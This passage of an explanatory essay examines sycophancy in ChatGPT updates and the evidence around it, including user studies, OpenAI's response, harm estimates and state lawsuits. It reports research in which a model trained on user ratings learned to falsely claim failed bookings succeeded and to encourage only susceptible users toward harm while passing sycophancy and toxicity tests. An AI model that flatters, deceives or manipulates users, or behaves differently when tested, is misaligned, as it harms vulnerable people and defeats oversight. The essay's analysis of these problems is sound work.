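A sycophancy test may not be a sufficient remedy, because the problem seems to extend beyond HH. The best evidence for this is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One set of questions used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had voted against the writer of each post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

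They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. A random half got a version that endorsed what they had done, and the rest got one that didn't. Afterwards, participants answered questions on seven-point scales.

| Participants' answers | Effect of the sycophantic version |
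|---|---|
| Quality of the chatbot's responses | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 |

A company that recorded only the first two rows would launch the sycophantic version. Cheng and colleagues used the same kind of randomized comparison as an A/B test, but they found the harm because they also asked about the conflict. In another of the experiments, telling participants that an AI had written the advice made them trust it less, but it influenced them just as much.

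The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral version, so they can't show whether users would also have rated a tactful but honest answer lower. Participants were all in the United States, and they reported their intentions after a single conversation. Some of them may have been right about their conflict, in which case being less willing to apologize did no harm. The 11 models are old by now, so the 49% doesn't describe today's chatbots, though people's liking for agreement is less likely to have changed.

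These findings may still hold even though HH's most vocal users hated it. People who complain online may not be typical, and flattery probably works best when users don't recognize it. Participants in the experiments often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair". If unrecognized flattery does work best, user feedback would eliminate crude flattery and leave the subtler kind, which is roughly what happened when OpenAI replaced HH with GG.

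### Flattering only the people who fall for it

Before the April update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied what could happen if a company trained a model directly on users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other AI models play the users and supply the ratings. They repeated a cycle of conversations, ratings and retraining until the ratings stopped improving.

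Harmful behavior appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error themselves and gave bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. When they rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them.

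The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions, encouraged them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Such models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before the training. A test that never includes a susceptible user would not trigger the behavior.

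Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the data worked better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

This is evidence that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't show that the mechanism operated at OpenAI. The model could easily recognize susceptible users from their descriptions, and it learned mainly from ratings, whereas OpenAI combined ratings with other signals. Real chatbots may still pick up similar cues from long conversations or memory. OpenAI has seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

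### What the four-week trial found

OpenAI had already begun to study whether ChatGPT affects people's emotional well-being. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers from OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people in autumn 2024 to use the chatbot daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

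The randomized part of the trial detected no significant effects on any of these outcomes, but that doesn't rule out modest ones. With about 327 people in each voice or text group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.22 standard deviations or more. For comparison, quitting Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. The trial didn't vary how sycophantic the chatbot was, so it provides no direct evidence about updates like HH.

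Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This correlation drew more attention than the trial's other findings. Heavy use may have made participants lonelier, or lonely people may have turned to the chatbot more. The researchers assigned the style of conversation but not the amount, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

The safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea made no progress for months, until news came out that some users had fared very badly. The critics were right that the study had not shown that heavy use causes harm. But a reminder is easy to add and remove, and OpenAI could have settled much of the argument by showing it to a random half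 of heavy users.

### What OpenAI changed

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It would act on qualitative evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. The first promise addresses the overruled warning most directly, but outsiders can't easily check it because they never see the updates OpenAI blocks.

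GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back more against delusions. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users might be in trouble. With 800 million weekly users, they imply the following numbers:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
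| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, and OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the figures a lot. Suppose 0.03% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector caught 80% of them but also flagged 0.046% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of all users, and about two-thirds of those flags would be wrong. A detector that missed most real cases could also flag 0.07%. The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since some of its users would have these problems without it.

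OpenAI estimated that its latest update had cut undesired responses in such conversations by 65% to 80% compared with the August version of GPT-5. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

An outside audit supports the claim that GPT-5 was an improvement. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had an AI model play a user drawn to conspiracy theories or delusions, and copied its messages by hand into ChatGPT. Over 20-turn conversations, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion or flattering the user, as GPT-5 did. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The audit covered only 14 scenarios per version, and both models are now out of date.

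The paper's warning about testing may stay relevant longer. Most researchers test models through OpenAI's API because they can automate it. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the ordinary chat window, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API than in the chat window. A test repeated through the API two months later gave the opposite result.

OpenAI has since given the model summaries of safety-related context so that it can detect risks that build gradually. In internal tests, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how much users liked responses with and without these summaries. A company that launched only what users preferred would have had no reason to add them.

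The pressure to increase use continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says people return because ChatGPT is useful, but people had also returned more often to HH.

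### The lawsuits

In 2026 US states began to argue that ChatGPT's agreeableness broke consumer protection law. Florida sued first, on June 1, accusing OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eleven days later, a coalition of 42 states demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

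Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so the complaints are not independent assessments of the evidence. Texas has also sued, alleging that the chatbot is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California has sued too, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

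These are allegations, and intent is one of the main points in dispute. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 statement and treats sycophancy as a designed feature of GPT-4o, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The two accounts of the April update support the narrower claim that OpenAI trained the model on approval, chose the version that brought people back most often, and released it after its own testers had objected, but did not set out to make it sycophantic.

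OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It wants industry-wide rules. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports the company's claim that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, mostly for learning, information or getting things done. But the average would still be under 15 minutes if 2% of teenage users spent three hours a day and the rest spent 11 minutes.
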